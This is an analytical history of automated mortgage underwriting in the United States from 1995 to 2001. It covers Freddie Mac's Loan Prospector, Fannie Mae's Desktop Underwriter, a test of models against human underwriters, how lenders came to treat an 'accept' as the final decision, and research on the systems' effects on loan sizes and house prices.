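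GE eventually compared GENIUS's recommendations with repayment. Loans that the system recommended declining but underwriters accepted became delinquent at nearly four times the rate of loans it recommended approving, so GENIUS could rank risks. The comparison is less informative about the underwriters because loans from below the cutoff should do worse however well the underwriters chose among them, as in the compliance newsletter's test of loan officers. To judge the underwriters, GE would have had to compare the loans they accepted with the loans they refused, but it did not insure the loans they refused.

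"Dead end" also slightly overstates what happened to the software. *Artificial intelligence at Countrywide* (Stobie and Winner, 1996) reports that CLUES was evaluating 600 loans a day in October 1996. *Countrywide Enlists MindBox For Loan Decision Support* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2003) reports that in December 2003 Countrywide extended a commercial decision engine to every branch office and to its website. Lenders kept using rule-based programs but lost faith in expert underwriters as the source of the rules.

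### How to estimate a default model

The alternative was to ignore what underwriters thought and look at which loans had gone bad. PMI, another mortgage insurer, had taken this approach since the 1980s, developing a statistical system that gave each loan a risk score from 1 to 100. Freddie Mac began extensive research on its own loans in the early 1990s.

The starting point was the one Fair, Isaac had used for its scorecards, a set of old files and a record of how each loan turned out. In the version that Avery and colleagues describe, a "bad" account might have a single payment 30 days late, or something more serious. The analyst takes her facts from an earlier period than the outcomes, so that the model uses only what a lender could have known in advance. She then estimates a weight for each fact, taking all of them together. In its simplest form the model is a linear regression:

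D = a + b₁ × (loan-to-value ratio) + b₂ × (credit score) + b₃ × (debt-to-income ratio) + … + error

D is 1 if the loan defaulted and 0 if it did not. The computer chooses the constant a and the weights b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that bring the predictions closest to what happened. Each weight measures how default changes with one fact among loans alike in the others. The lender puts a new application's numbers into the formula, gets an estimated chance of default, and compares it with a cutoff.

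The weight on the loan-to-value ratio was no surprise. Among the loans from 1975 to 1983, 1.11 percent of those with ratios of 71 to 80 percent defaulted, compared with 6.20 percent of those with ratios of 91 to 95 percent. The credit score was more controversial. Many lenders doubted that a score designed for credit cards could predict mortgage defaults, and the leading academic theory of the time supported them. Under that theory, a borrower defaults when the house is worth sufficiently less than the debt, regardless of her personal characteristics. If she loses her job before then, she borrows elsewhere until she finds a new one.

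Borrowers who lose their jobs often cannot borrow elsewhere. In later theories, default therefore requires two events: the house is worth less than the loan, and the borrower suffers a shock such as unemployment or illness. A borrower who suffers only the shock can sell the house and repay the loan. A high credit score may indicate a steady job or savings, which make a shock less likely to end in missed payments. Freddie Mac's researchers found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as those with scores above 660.

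Underwriters had treated the debt-to-income ratio as one of their main safeguards, but Avery and colleagues summarize the research as finding it "at best, only weakly related" to default once other factors are taken into account. The theory of two events suggests why. If the nurse with a ratio of 42 percent lost her job, she could not pay her mortgage, and neither could a colleague who had started at 28 percent and lost hers, because neither would have an income.

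However, the models behind this finding, like the early scorecards, learned only from approved loans, and underwriters approved a high ratio mainly when the borrower had some other strength. If the file recorded that strength, the regression could account for it. But if the underwriter had noticed something the data did not contain, such as an upcoming promotion, the borrowers with high ratios in the data were safer than borrowers with high ratios in general. The models would then understate the risk of a high ratio, partly because the underwriters had chosen those borrowers well.

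### Freddie Mac's letter of July 1995

On July 11, 1995, Michael Stamper, Freddie Mac's executive vice president for risk management, wrote to the lenders that sold it loans and encouraged them to use credit scores. He divided borrowers into three bands by FICO score. Underwriters should do a "basic" review of the file for a score over 660 and a "comprehensive" review for a score between 620 and 660. For a score below 620, they should be "cautious" and examine every aspect of the borrower's credit history in detail. Fannie Mae recommended the same cutoffs in October.

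Under these instructions a person still reviewed every application. In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, said the company had been the first major player to advocate scores as an aid to manual underwriting. Under the bands, underwriters were to give the riskiest borrowers the most attention, which also fits the idea that firms apply closer human control where more is at risk.

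But the letter also suggested what the underwriter should conclude. She was to treat a score below 620 as a "strong indicator that the borrower does not show sufficient willingness to repay" unless there were extenuating circumstances, so her detailed review was a search for reasons to depart from the score. A score of 720 or higher could compensate for a debt-to-income ratio somewhat above the usual guideline, if she confirmed that the borrower's credit was excellent. An underwriter who followed the letter looked at the score first and used it to guide her reading of everything else.

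### The Gold Measure Worksheet

Freddie Mac also put its default research into the Gold Measure Worksheet, a one-page scorecard that an underwriter could complete by hand in a few minutes. The worksheet was meant for Affordable Gold, a program begun in 1992 for borrowers who did not qualify under the ordinary rules. The program raised the usual ceiling on total debt payments from 36 to 38 percent of income, and in some cases to 42 percent, and accepted smaller down payments.

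The worksheet assigns "risk units" to each feature of a loan. Positive units count against the application and negative ones count in its favor. A loan meets Freddie Mac's standard if its total is 15 or less. Foote and colleagues use the worksheet to assess three hypothetical 30-year loans.

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| FICO score | over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | over 790: −16 |
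| Debt-to-income ratio | over 50.5%: +30 | below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2 to 3: 0 | 2 to 3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | fixed: 0 | fixed: 0 | adjustable: +6 |
| Total risk units | 14 | 17 | 15 |

The borrower on Loan A spends more than half her income on debt, which adds 30 units, twice the allowance of 15. Her excellent credit score takes off 16, so she passes with 14. The borrower on Loan B has the same down payment and a low debt-to-income ratio. His only weakness is a credit score of 640, which adds 17 units, so he fails. Loan C has almost no down payment, a very high debt-to-income ratio and an adjustable interest rate, which together add 37 units. The borrower's credit score and five months of savings take off 22, leaving 15, exactly the allowance.

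A knock-out rule with a debt-to-income ceiling of 36 percent would have produced the opposite result in all three cases, rejecting A and C whatever their other merits and passing B. Schnare said that the old guidelines had "some real truth in them" but gave no way to trade off one factor against another, or to notice when several modest risks added up to a serious one.

Foote and colleagues conclude that the worksheet gave the debt-to-income ratio low importance. This is consistent with a good score being able to outweigh the ratio, but it seems too strong for the highest ratios. Moving from the lowest ratio in the table to the highest adds 30 units, and moving from the best score to 640 adds 33, so the two matter about equally over these ranges. If the borrower on Loan A had scored 640, her total would have been 47, and no amount of savings in the table would have made the loan acceptable.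 The ratio still counted heavily under the worksheet, but a high ratio no longer ruled out approval by itself.

### A thousand loans rated twice

The comparison between this worksheet and human underwriters began with a dispute over loan quality. Freddie Mac had bought about 1,000 loans from one large lender through Affordable Gold, and Freddie Mac's quality-control staff then reported that the loans fell outside the company's guidelines. John Straka described what happened next in a 2000 article, and Foote and colleagues retell his account.

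Freddie Mac first used the worksheet to score a sample of 700 of the loans. This took a few hours and suggested that only about half were "investment quality", meaning good enough for Freddie Mac to buy. Human underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 files and also found about half to be good enough. The two halves overlapped but differed substantially, so at least one method had to be making a lot of mistakes.

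Freddie Mac already owned the loans, so it could observe how all of them performed, including those that either method would have refused. GE's comparison had lacked this information. Over the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of loans that passed, and were 30 days late nine times as often. Loans that the underwriters had rated below standard performed almost exactly like those they had approved. Straka wrote that six months of review had done "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

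In a 2002 article, Susan Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn returned to the same loans, replacing the worksheet with Loan Prospector. They ran the loans through recreated versions of its 1995 and 2000 models and compared the results with the underwriters' ratings. The lender had made the loans in 1993 and 1994, and the researchers followed them until mid-2001, counting any that fell 90 days behind as delinquent. They reported each group's delinquency rate relative to the average for all the loans, so a group at 2.00 was delinquent twice as often as average.

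The underwriters accepted 51.6 percent of the loans, and these had a relative delinquency rate of 1.04. The loans they rejected did slightly better, at 0.96. The 1995 model accepted 44.8 percent, and these loans had a delinquency rate of about one fifth of the average. The 2000 model accepted more than 87 percent, with a relative delinquency rate of 0.70.

Gates and colleagues break the same results down by whether the model and the underwriters agreed.

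| | Share of loans, 1995 model | Relative delinquency | Share of loans, 2000 model | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Model accepts, underwriters reject | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Model rejects, underwriters accept | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Both reject | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

The 1995 model and the underwriters disagreed on about 48 percent of the loans, close to the 50 percent expected if both had decided by coin toss. Where they disagreed, the model was right far more often. Loans that the model accepted and the underwriters rejected were delinquent at a fifth of the average rate, as were loans that both accepted. Loans that the underwriters accepted and the model rejected were delinquent at 1.75 times the average rate. Once the model had rated a loan, the underwriter's opinion added nothing useful. Among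 the loans the model rejected, those the underwriters had accepted did slightly worse than those they had also rejected.

Gates, Perry and Zorn attribute the 2000 model's higher acceptance rate to greater accuracy and to Freddie Mac's growing confidence in the technology. The figures suggest that confidence accounted for much of the rise, which makes the result less impressive than it first appears. Multiplying each group's share of the loans by its delinquency rate gives its contribution to total delinquencies. By this calculation, the loans accepted by the 1995 model accounted for about 9 percent of all delinquencies, those accepted by the underwriters about 54 percent, and those accepted by the 2000 model about 62 percent. On balance, the loans that the newer model accepted and the older one did not were delinquent about 1.2 times as often as the average. Freddie Mac was deliberately taking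 more risk, and the model did not determine how much. The 1995 model is therefore the fairer comparison with the underwriters, because it accepted a similar share of the loans.

### How much the contest can prove

The gap between the 1995 model and the underwriters is too large to be due to chance. A note on the regression in Gates and colleagues implies that a 50 percent chance of delinquency was about 4.8 times the average, so the average was roughly 10 percent, or 100 of the 1,000 loans. The model's accept group would then contain about ten delinquent loans and its reject group about ninety. The finer comparisons are much less reliable. The finding that human opinion made no difference among the loans the model accepted is based on two groups with identical delinquency rates of 0.21 times the average, which would have had only about five delinquent loans each.

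The choice of loans was also biased against the underwriters. The lender's own staff had already underwritten every loan by hand. If they did the job moderately well, they had removed the applicants whom an experienced person could recognize as bad risks, leaving little for a second group with similar training to find. No statistical model had screened the loans, so a model did not have this handicap. Freddie Mac's quality-control staff found the loans outside its guidelines, which suggests that the first review was lax. That weakens the objection but does not remove it. Settling the matter would have required lending to a random selection of applicants, including the hopeless ones, which no lender wants to do.

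All the loans also came from one lender and one program, whose borrowers had modest incomes and small down payments and may have been unusually hard to tell apart by the traditional signs. The economy grew for nearly all of 1993 to 2001, and house prices rose in most of the country, so few of these borrowers would have faced a large fall in the value of their homes. The comparison therefore tested how well each method identified borrowers likely to fall behind in good times. It could show little about whether underwriters were right to be cautious about a small down payment or a stretched income.

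The 2000 model had another advantage because Freddie Mac completed it when most of the results were already known. Freddie Mac also owned the loans, so some of them may have been in the data used to build the model. The 1995 version was built before anyone could observe how loans made in 1993 and 1994 would perform over the next six years.

Freddie Mac ran the test itself. It owned the loans, the worksheet and Loan Prospector, its employees published the results, and it had something to gain from them. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority, Low-Income Applicants* described the 2002 article as potentially pivotal for new class-action lawsuits against Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This doesn't mean the figures are wrong, but a company that lost such a contest would have had little reason to publish it, and nobody outside Freddie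 Mac could repeat the test without its loans and its proprietary model.

Outside support existed for the narrower claim that credit scores help to predict which mortgages go bad. Federal Reserve economists found this in their own data, and the Federal Reserve published the article, by Avery and colleagues, in July 1996. A Wall Street analyst quoted in American Banker's *Fed Gives a Boost to Credit Scoring in Home Loans* said there could be no better "third-party endorsement". The economists had not tested whether underwriters could also predict which mortgages would go bad, though they pointed out that loan officers differ in experience and in their views of risk.

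Even with these reservations, the contest is fairly strong evidence that underwriters were poor at weighing the facts in a file. The loans in their two piles performed alike, and the bias in the choice of loans can explain only part of that. A plausible reason is that defaults are rare, which would leave underwriters at any lender with little experience of them. A $340,000 mortgage gives an underwriter more reason to be careful than a $5,000 loan would, but no more experience of default.

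Weighing the facts was only part of an underwriter's job. Before either method could rate these loans, somebody had to collect the pay stubs, call the employers and order the appraisals, and the worksheet was only as accurate as the numbers people wrote on it. The contest did not measure how well people catch a forged document or an inflated appraisal, or how well an underwriter would do if she could see the model's rating and disagree with it when she had information the model lacked. The people who spent six months on the files worked without the model, while the lenders who were starting to install Loan Prospector would have both human underwriters and a model.

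## How a system's "accept" became the lending decision, 1995 to 2003

Lenders that installed Loan Prospector or Desktop Underwriter gained a model for predicting default and learned early whether the company buying the loan would accept it. Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector commercially in February 1995, starting with the nine lenders that had tested it. American Banker's *Freddie Rolls Out High-Tech Underwriting System* reported that Freddie Mac could now evaluate a loan for purchase before the lender closed it. A lender that underwrote by hand had to apply the guidelines itself and might learn only after the sale that the buyer's staff disagreed, as happened with the thousand Affordable Gold loans.

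### What each output did

An early version of Loan Prospector approved a loan, referred it to an underwriter with advice on what might make it risky, or labeled it "caution" if the risk was highest, according to American Banker's *Freddie*. Later versions returned only two results for any one type of loan. *Subprime Markets, the Role of GSEs, and Risk-Based Pricing* (Temkin, Johnson and Levy, 2002), a study for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), takes the definitions from the user guides of 1999 and 2000. After an "accept", the lender had no further underwriting to do. After a "caution" on a conventional loan, or a "refer" on a government-backed one, a person had to underwrite the file before the lender could approve it. Desktop Underwriter returned "accept", "refer", "refer with caution" for statistically riskier loans, or "out of scope" for loans that the software had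 no rules or model to assess.

*The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization* (Passmore and Sparks, 1997) describes the same choice from the buyer's side, where Freddie Mac "either agrees to purchase the mortgage or refers it to traditional underwriting". Neither system rejected applicants, which only the lender could do.

If the software returned "accept" for a nurse whose debt payments would take 42 percent of her income, the lender confirmed her job and income and closed the loan. Nobody at the lender had to decide whether 42 percent was too much. If the software returned "caution", an underwriter read the file for something it might have missed, such as an illness that had cut her income for a year and was unlikely to return.

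Lenders also did less to verify the facts in an application. In American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, a Fannie Mae vice president said that lenders now confirmed the borrower's employment verbally for a fifth to a quarter of the company's new loans. Previously they had needed a pay stub or tax form every time. Pafenberg (2004) reports in *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era*, a paper from the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, that both companies accepted simpler appraisals on low-risk loans. Where a statistical model could value the house, an inspector often just drove past to confirm that it existed and looked sound.

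Lenders therefore kept case-by-case review for the loans the software rated as risky and largely gave it up for the rest. The riskiest borrowers got the most attention, as they had under Freddie Mac's letter of July 1995, but the software's rating now determined which files got a close reading at all. An underwriter could correct the mistake if the model rated a good loan as risky, but a bad loan rated as safe went through with only a check of its documents. The size of the loan made no obvious difference, and by 1997 Freddie Mac had extended its models to "jumbo" mortgages, which were too large for it to buy.

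### Slow adoption, then the refinancing boom of 1998

Lenders adopted the systems slowly. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that in the first half of 1997, two years after the release, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. They also used the two companies' annual reports to collect figures on the share of each company's loan purchases that had gone through its own system.

| | Fannie Mae purchases | Freddie Mac purchases |
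|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

Other published figures are higher. Stanton (1999), in *Credit Scoring and Loan Scoring*, puts the systems' share at about 40 percent of all new mortgages within two years. Freddie Mac told the trade press in 1999 that Loan Prospector had processed more than 75 percent of its purchases. The annual reports are probably more reliable, since both companies were promoting their systems and some of the higher numbers may have been projections. In late 1996, Freddie Mac expected to score half its loans by the end of 1997, more than twice the share it later reported.

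Price was one obstacle. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in November 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. A representative of the lender InterFirst said, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." The systems also connected poorly with the software lenders used for the rest of the process, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had separate data standards.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also refused to accept each other's results. A lender that wanted to compare their offers had to run the loan twice and pay twice, so most chose the system of the company they already sold to. Fleet Mortgage, which sold about 60 percent of its business to Fannie Mae, called having two systems "impractical". Some mortgage bankers feared that the software would let the two companies take over their business. Angelo Mozilo of Countrywide, which had its own system to protect,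 was the most vocal.

The refinancing boom of 1998 gave lenders a stronger reason to use automated underwriting. When interest rates fall, applications can multiply within months, but a new underwriter needs years of experience. Lenders had handled earlier booms by hiring large numbers of underwriters, and Countrywide's developers recalled a "serious shortage" of qualified ones. In 1996 one lender had said that Loan Prospector did not seem to save any money after fees, but that the systems could lower costs "in volatile periods". In 1998 Fannie Mae's system processed nearly two million loans, according to Stanton, and lenders kept up with record demand.

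Use of the systems continued to rise after the boom. Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003* (2004) reports that Loan Prospector assessed 38,248 loans in 1995, 2.07 million in 1998 and 9.5 million in 2003. A shortage of underwriters can explain why lenders adopted the software in 1998, but not why they relied on it more after the shortage eased.

The share levelled off at around 60 percent, but automated systems also assessed some of the other 40 percent, because both companies had agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had run through other systems. Norwest, for example, agreed around 1999 to sell exclusively to Freddie Mac and in return used a different system instead of Loan Prospector. Pafenberg cites an industry survey estimate that about three quarters of all mortgages made in 2002 had gone through an automated system. By then, 69 percent of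 the lenders surveyed had Desktop Underwriter and 73 percent had Loan Prospector, so at least four in ten had both.

### Cost and speed

Passmore and Sparks estimate the savings at about $1,000 a loan, while Freddie Mac claimed $300 to $650, according to an American Banker report from a refinancing wave, apparently that of 1998. Passmore and Sparks also describe Freddie Mac's charges as "minimal", which is hard to reconcile with the 1995 price of $400 an approval unless the price had fallen by 1997. At the 1995 price, a lender that saved $300 to $650 would have been left with little or nothing, which is roughly what lenders were saying at the time.

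The savings also came mainly from the easy files. An underwriter needs little time to approve an applicant with excellent credit, and the software saved most of that time. When the result was "caution", the lender paid for both the software and an underwriter.

The systems gave answers quickly, but closing a loan still took weeks. In 1995 Loan Prospector took up to 72 hours to evaluate a borrower and the property. A few years later a mortgage executive in Kansas said that an answer came back in four minutes. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early adopters with similar lenders between 1993 and 1996 and found that the time from application to closing fell by 3.6 days with Loan Prospector and 3.0 days with Desktop Underwriter. Much of the remaining time was spent on work that the software did not do.

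Refusals sped up more, by about 11 days with Loan Prospector and 6 with Desktop Underwriter. This is a little surprising, because an application without an "accept" was supposed to go to a person for a slower review. Perhaps underwriters could turn to the weak files sooner, or some lenders stopped reviewing them and treated "caution" as a refusal. The data cannot separate these explanations.

Evidence on staffing is thin. Fannie Mae said productivity had risen 14 percent since 1995, measured as the year's total lending divided by employment in mortgage banking. That measure would rise in any refinancing boom, with or without software, and it counts everyone in the industry rather than underwriters alone. Temkin and colleagues wrote to nineteen lenders and, in the winter of 2000, interviewed the six that agreed. Three had increased their volume while keeping staff numbers fairly constant.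 At one, junior administrative staff ran each application through the system first, and experienced underwriters worked only on those it did not accept. One lender said its underwriters now had more time for borderline applicants and approved more of them as a result.

Even Freddie Mac's higher estimate of the saving, $650, is less than 0.2 percent of a $340,000 mortgage. That would have been a poor reason to give up a useful check if the lender had risked the whole loan. But a lender that sold the nurse's loan mainly risked a demand to buy it back, and an "accept" could make that less likely too.

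### Relief from the lender's promises

After an automated approval, the loan's buyer could release the lender from some of its representations and warranties. By the winter of 2000, one of the six lenders in the HUD study had a "limited waiver" for applications that its system approved immediately. The system was the lender's own, which means Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were willing to grant waivers for approvals made by software other than their own.

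Freddie Mac's *Methods of underwriting* (2017), a section of the guide that binds its sellers, sets out a later version of the terms. If a loan meets certain requirements, the seller does not have to warrant that the borrower is creditworthy. For an "accept" loan, the seller also does not have to judge the "layering of risk" (whether several modest weaknesses add up to a serious one), because the software has already done so. For most "caution" loans, the guide states that the layering is probably excessive and that the loan is unlikely to meet Freddie Mac's requirements. The first waivers may have been narrower.

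Under terms like these, an underwriter had little to gain by disagreeing with the system. If she turned the nurse down after an "accept", her employer lost a loan it could have sold, and if she approved the nurse after a "caution", the lender might have to buy the loan back. Fair-lending examiners also scrutinized overrides, which gave her another reason to follow the system.

By 2000 the software could find an applicant ineligible for an ordinary loan but eligible for a more expensive one. One of the six lenders generally followed that recommendation instead of having its underwriters look for grounds to approve the ordinary loan. It gave as its reason that it would have to repurchase the mortgage if an underwriter made a mistake.

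### Rules that lenders could not read

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had always published their guidelines for manual underwriting, so a lender could work out whether a loan met them. Loan Prospector's rules were proprietary and approved some loans that the published rules did not, so a lender without the software could not know that those loans were acceptable. Foote and colleagues quote an example from a 1996 article by Peter Mahoney and Peter Zorn about Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a home for $105,500. The payments would take nearly 45 percent of her income, and many lenders would have refused her. Automated underwriting led to her approval in three days.

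A competing system could apply the published rules perfectly and still miss such loans. Countrywide's scoring model included an estimate of how likely Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac was to buy each loan. Lenders also couldn't keep loans they sold to the two companies away from the software by refusing to use it, because Pafenberg reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each used a version of their system to evaluate, at purchase, any loan that had not already gone through it.

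An "accept" was also useful for loans that a lender did not plan to sell to either company, because it certified that the loan met the standards of the main market. Some lenders ran every application through a system before any person underwrote it.

The companies' secrecy and dominance both drew criticism. In 1996 the Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional Federal Reserve banks, discussed the concern that the two companies would dominate automated underwriting as they already dominated the buying of mortgages. Critics of automated pricing worried that a system might include factors that correlated with race but did not predict repayment. Outsiders had so little information that Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, and Sparks had to infer from published material, including the Gold Measure Worksheet, that Loan Prospector gave most of the weight to the credit score.

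In 2000 Freddie Mac disclosed the factors that its system considered, but not how it weighted them. The memo from Duke University (2021) cites a list of this kind, arranged under the three Cs, that Freddie Mac last updated in 2019. Lenders could also download the user guides, which showed every field they had to fill in. From these, lenders could tell that the software considered the nurse's debts and savings, but not whether a ratio of 42 percent would count heavily against her, or how much more in savings would make up for it. They could find out only by running her application. According to Stanton, programs were available by 1999 that advised lenders which factors they might adjust to make a loan acceptable.

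HUD published conditions for any system that assessed loans for the Federal Housing Administration, a large government insurer. The system's owner had to show, on an adequate sample of the agency's own mortgages, that the system predicted default. The owner also had to supply the analyses the agency needed to decide how much risk to allow in an "accept". HUD scrutinized the elements of the scorecard as part of this system-level review, and it could withhold approval. An ordinary lender had no such power over software that belonged to its main customer.

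Even if a lender's own judgment no longer affected who got a loan, it could still affect who bore the risk, because the lender chose whether to sell the loans the buyer accepted. In Passmore and Sparks's model, a lender that can tell which accepted loans are safer earns most by keeping those and selling the riskier ones, as long as the buyer's price lies between what the two kinds are worth. Cheaper screening makes this easier, so automated underwriting lowers the buyer's profits in the model. Fannie Mae's chairman, Jim Johnson, was already worried about this in 1995, when he told mortgage bankers that the loans they delivered had to resemble the rest of their lending.

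### When the recommendation became the decision

From the start, an "accept" was close to a final approval at any lender that meant to sell the loan, because the buyer had agreed to take it and the lender had no further underwriting to do. Between 1995 and 2003, this came to cover many more loans. Loan Prospector had scored about a fifth of Freddie Mac's purchases in October 1996, and by 2000 the two systems were processing more than half of the loans both companies bought. Freddie Mac said that most of the loans processed were accepted. The year 2000 is therefore a reasonable date for when software began to decide the typical approval.

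The interviews from that winter support this. All six lenders still had a person look at every application. At the two whose routines Temkin and colleagues describe most fully, the review of an accepted loan was either "cursory" or limited to the borrower's documents and the property. Neither kind of review would lead anyone to question the rating. The interviews do not show how often anyone overrode an "accept", and six lenders that volunteered cannot represent thousands.

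People continued to make the decision to refuse loans for longer. A specialist whom Passmore and Sparks quote wrote in 1995 that software worked best on very good and very bad credit records, and that the "large gray area" between them needed human judgment. By 2000 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were extending their systems into that area. Fannie Mae's Expanded Approval program, which began in July 2000, sorted many "refer with caution" loans into three risk levels, and lenders could make the loans in each level at a higher price. Freddie Mac's software identified "caution" loans that qualified for a similar "A-minus" product. Lenders could now immediately approve applicants who would previously have needed an underwriter's review. A nurse recovering from a year of illness, for example, might get her loan the same day but pay more than she needed to, because nobody had read her file to find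 out why her credit had suffered.

Five of the six lenders offered these products. Three first had an underwriter check whether the applicant deserved an ordinary loan, while two offered the more expensive one without that check. One of the two was the lender that feared repurchase, and the other said the system was difficult to override. Freddie Mac explicitly left the choice of whether to override it to the lender. The habit of treating the output as final has lasted. Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024) still told loan originators that a "caution" need not be a "hard stop".

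## What the new automated rules did to borrowing and house prices, 1995 to 2001

As lenders came to treat an "accept" as final, the software's rules became their lending policy. Those rules were looser than the ones underwriters had followed, most clearly on how much of a borrower's income could go to debt. Economists agree that this let many people borrow more, but disagree about whether it also raised house prices.

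### The old limit of 36 percent

The manual guidelines of the early 1990s normally capped the debt-to-income ratio at about 36 percent, though underwriters had some discretion. Lenders testing Loan Prospector in 1994 reported that it accepted higher ratios. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a 1996 Washington Post article about cases where it accepted ratios as high as 72 percent. In those early years, borrowers approved with high ratios generally had something to offset them, such as a strong credit score, a large down payment or substantial savings. By 1999, both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac seem to have allowed high ratios in a much broader set of cases.

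A limit of 72 percent would stop very few people. About 7 percent of the applications lenders reported in 2018 had ratios above 60 percent, and 58 percent had ratios above 36 percent.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan work out how large a loan the old limit allowed. At the 1995 interest rate of about 8 percent, a year's payments on a 30-year mortgage came to about 8.8 percent of the loan. Property tax and insurance cost about 1.75 percent of the home's value, which is 2.2 percent of the loan if the buyer borrowed 80 percent of the price. The total is about 11 percent of the loan each year, so:

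debt-to-income ratio (%) ≈ 11 × (loan ÷ annual income) + other debts (% of income)

Payments on a loan of 2.5 times income therefore took 27.5 percent of income. If car payments and other obligations took another 8.5 percent, the borrower was at the 36 percent limit. About three quarters of recent buyers paid less than that on other debts and could borrow somewhat more.

By the same formula, a household that earned $40,000 and had those other debts could borrow $100,000 under the 36 percent limit, about $133,000 under a 45 percent limit, and about $231,000 under a 72 percent limit.

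Freddie Mac's justification was the finding that the starting ratio predicts default only weakly, because a borrower who loses her job cannot pay however low the ratio was. A low ratio helps if she loses only part of her income. If two borrowers start at 28 and 42 percent and each loses a third of her income, their ratios rise to 42 and 63 percent, and the first is more likely to keep up with payments. But Foote and colleagues argue that individual incomes vary so much that a low starting ratio may give the lender little protection. When Freddie Mac disclosed the 14 factors in its model in 2000, the ratio was on the list but not among the three most important.

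This finding applies to individual borrowers in a given housing market. It implies that a borrower with a strong credit record is not much riskier at 45 percent than at 36, but it does not show what happens to house prices when many buyers can suddenly bid a third more.

### Separating the rules from the software

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, in the May 2026 revision of their paper, compare early users of two automated underwriting systems. Early adopters may also have been more ambitious than other lenders, so a simple before-and-after comparison would prove little. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector came with new statistical rules, while the first versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mainly automated its old ones. Both groups automated at the same time, but only the Loan Prospector users changed their lending standards. Lenders' choice of system depended mainly on which of the two companies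 they already sold loans to.

The study compares nine early users of Loan Prospector with seventeen of Desktop Underwriter, using about 675,000 home-purchase loans made between 1992 and 1996. The loans compared were made in the same ZIP code and year, went to borrowers in the same quarter of the income distribution, and were sold to the same type of buyer. The data do not include debt-to-income ratios, so the study counts loans of more than 2.5 times income, roughly the point at which a borrower with fairly high other debts would have reached the old limit.

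Before the change, about 22 percent of loans were that large. The share rose about 2 percentage points more at the Loan Prospector lenders than at the others, or roughly 10 percent of its earlier level. The average loan had been about twice the borrower's income, and it grew by an extra 5 percent of income at the Loan Prospector lenders.

The best evidence that the rules caused this comes from loans they should barely have affected. Government-backed loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae had to meet other requirements, regardless of Loan Prospector's result. The share of large loans did not change among these but rose by 5 percentage points among the rest. A lender that had simply become more aggressive would probably have made larger loans of both kinds.

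Both systems sped up closings by a few days, but only the new rules made the loans larger.

The estimated increase in high loan-to-income lending has shrunk across versions of the paper. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024), an earlier version, put it at around 30 percent. The January 2025 version put it at around 18 percent, and the current version puts it at 10 percent. These versions all estimate an increase, but its size may change again.

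### The effect on local house prices

To estimate the effect on house prices, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared 6,426 ZIP codes by the share of mortgages that early Loan Prospector lenders held there in 1993, before those lenders had the system. Prices rose by an extra 1.8 percent over the next three years where that share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher. Prices in these ZIP codes had not been growing faster before.

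Two further tests support the result. The first used lenders that resembled the Loan Prospector group but had not adopted either system early, and found no effect on prices. The second found no significant effect where early users of Desktop Underwriter had a large share, which suggests that faster processing alone did not raise prices.

The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction. If lenders with an extra 4.4 percent of the market each raise their share of large loans by 2 points, the share in the whole ZIP code should rise by less than a tenth of a point. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that it rose by about one point, more than ten times as much. James Vickery, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, raised a similar objection to an early draft in *Discussion of: Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2021). He asked how the effect on a whole county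 could be much larger than the effect on the lenders themselves, when they usually had less than 5 percent of the market.

Some amplification is plausible, because rising prices force every buyer to borrow more and competing lenders may have relaxed their own standards to keep up. But a tenfold gap is a lot for these effects to explain, and something else about these places may have contributed. The evidence that the rules made loans larger is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much they raised prices.

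Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also make a rough national estimate, which assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first lenders and includes Desktop Underwriter from 1997, when it began to apply similar rules. By this estimate, the two systems would have raised American house prices by 16 percent between 1993 and 2005. They warn that these assumptions are strong. The calculation takes an effect measured between places a few percentage points apart in market share and applies it to systems that came to process more than half of the two companies' loans. It also assumes that enough money was available to fund the larger mortgages, since otherwise interest rates would have risen and offset some of the effect. The estimate therefore shows only that a national effect is plausible.

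### The case against a large effect on prices

Foote and colleagues agree that the new models loosened the link between income and borrowing. They measured how closely the size of new mortgages followed borrowers' incomes each year. People with higher incomes take out larger loans, but this relationship weakened during the 1990s as lower-income buyers borrowed more relative to their incomes. The timing only partly fits the new technology, because the decline began around 1990, before either system existed. Foote and colleagues accept that government efforts to expand lending to lower-income households may explain some of the early decline, but they doubt that policy explains all of it, because the relationship stayed weak after the policies changed.

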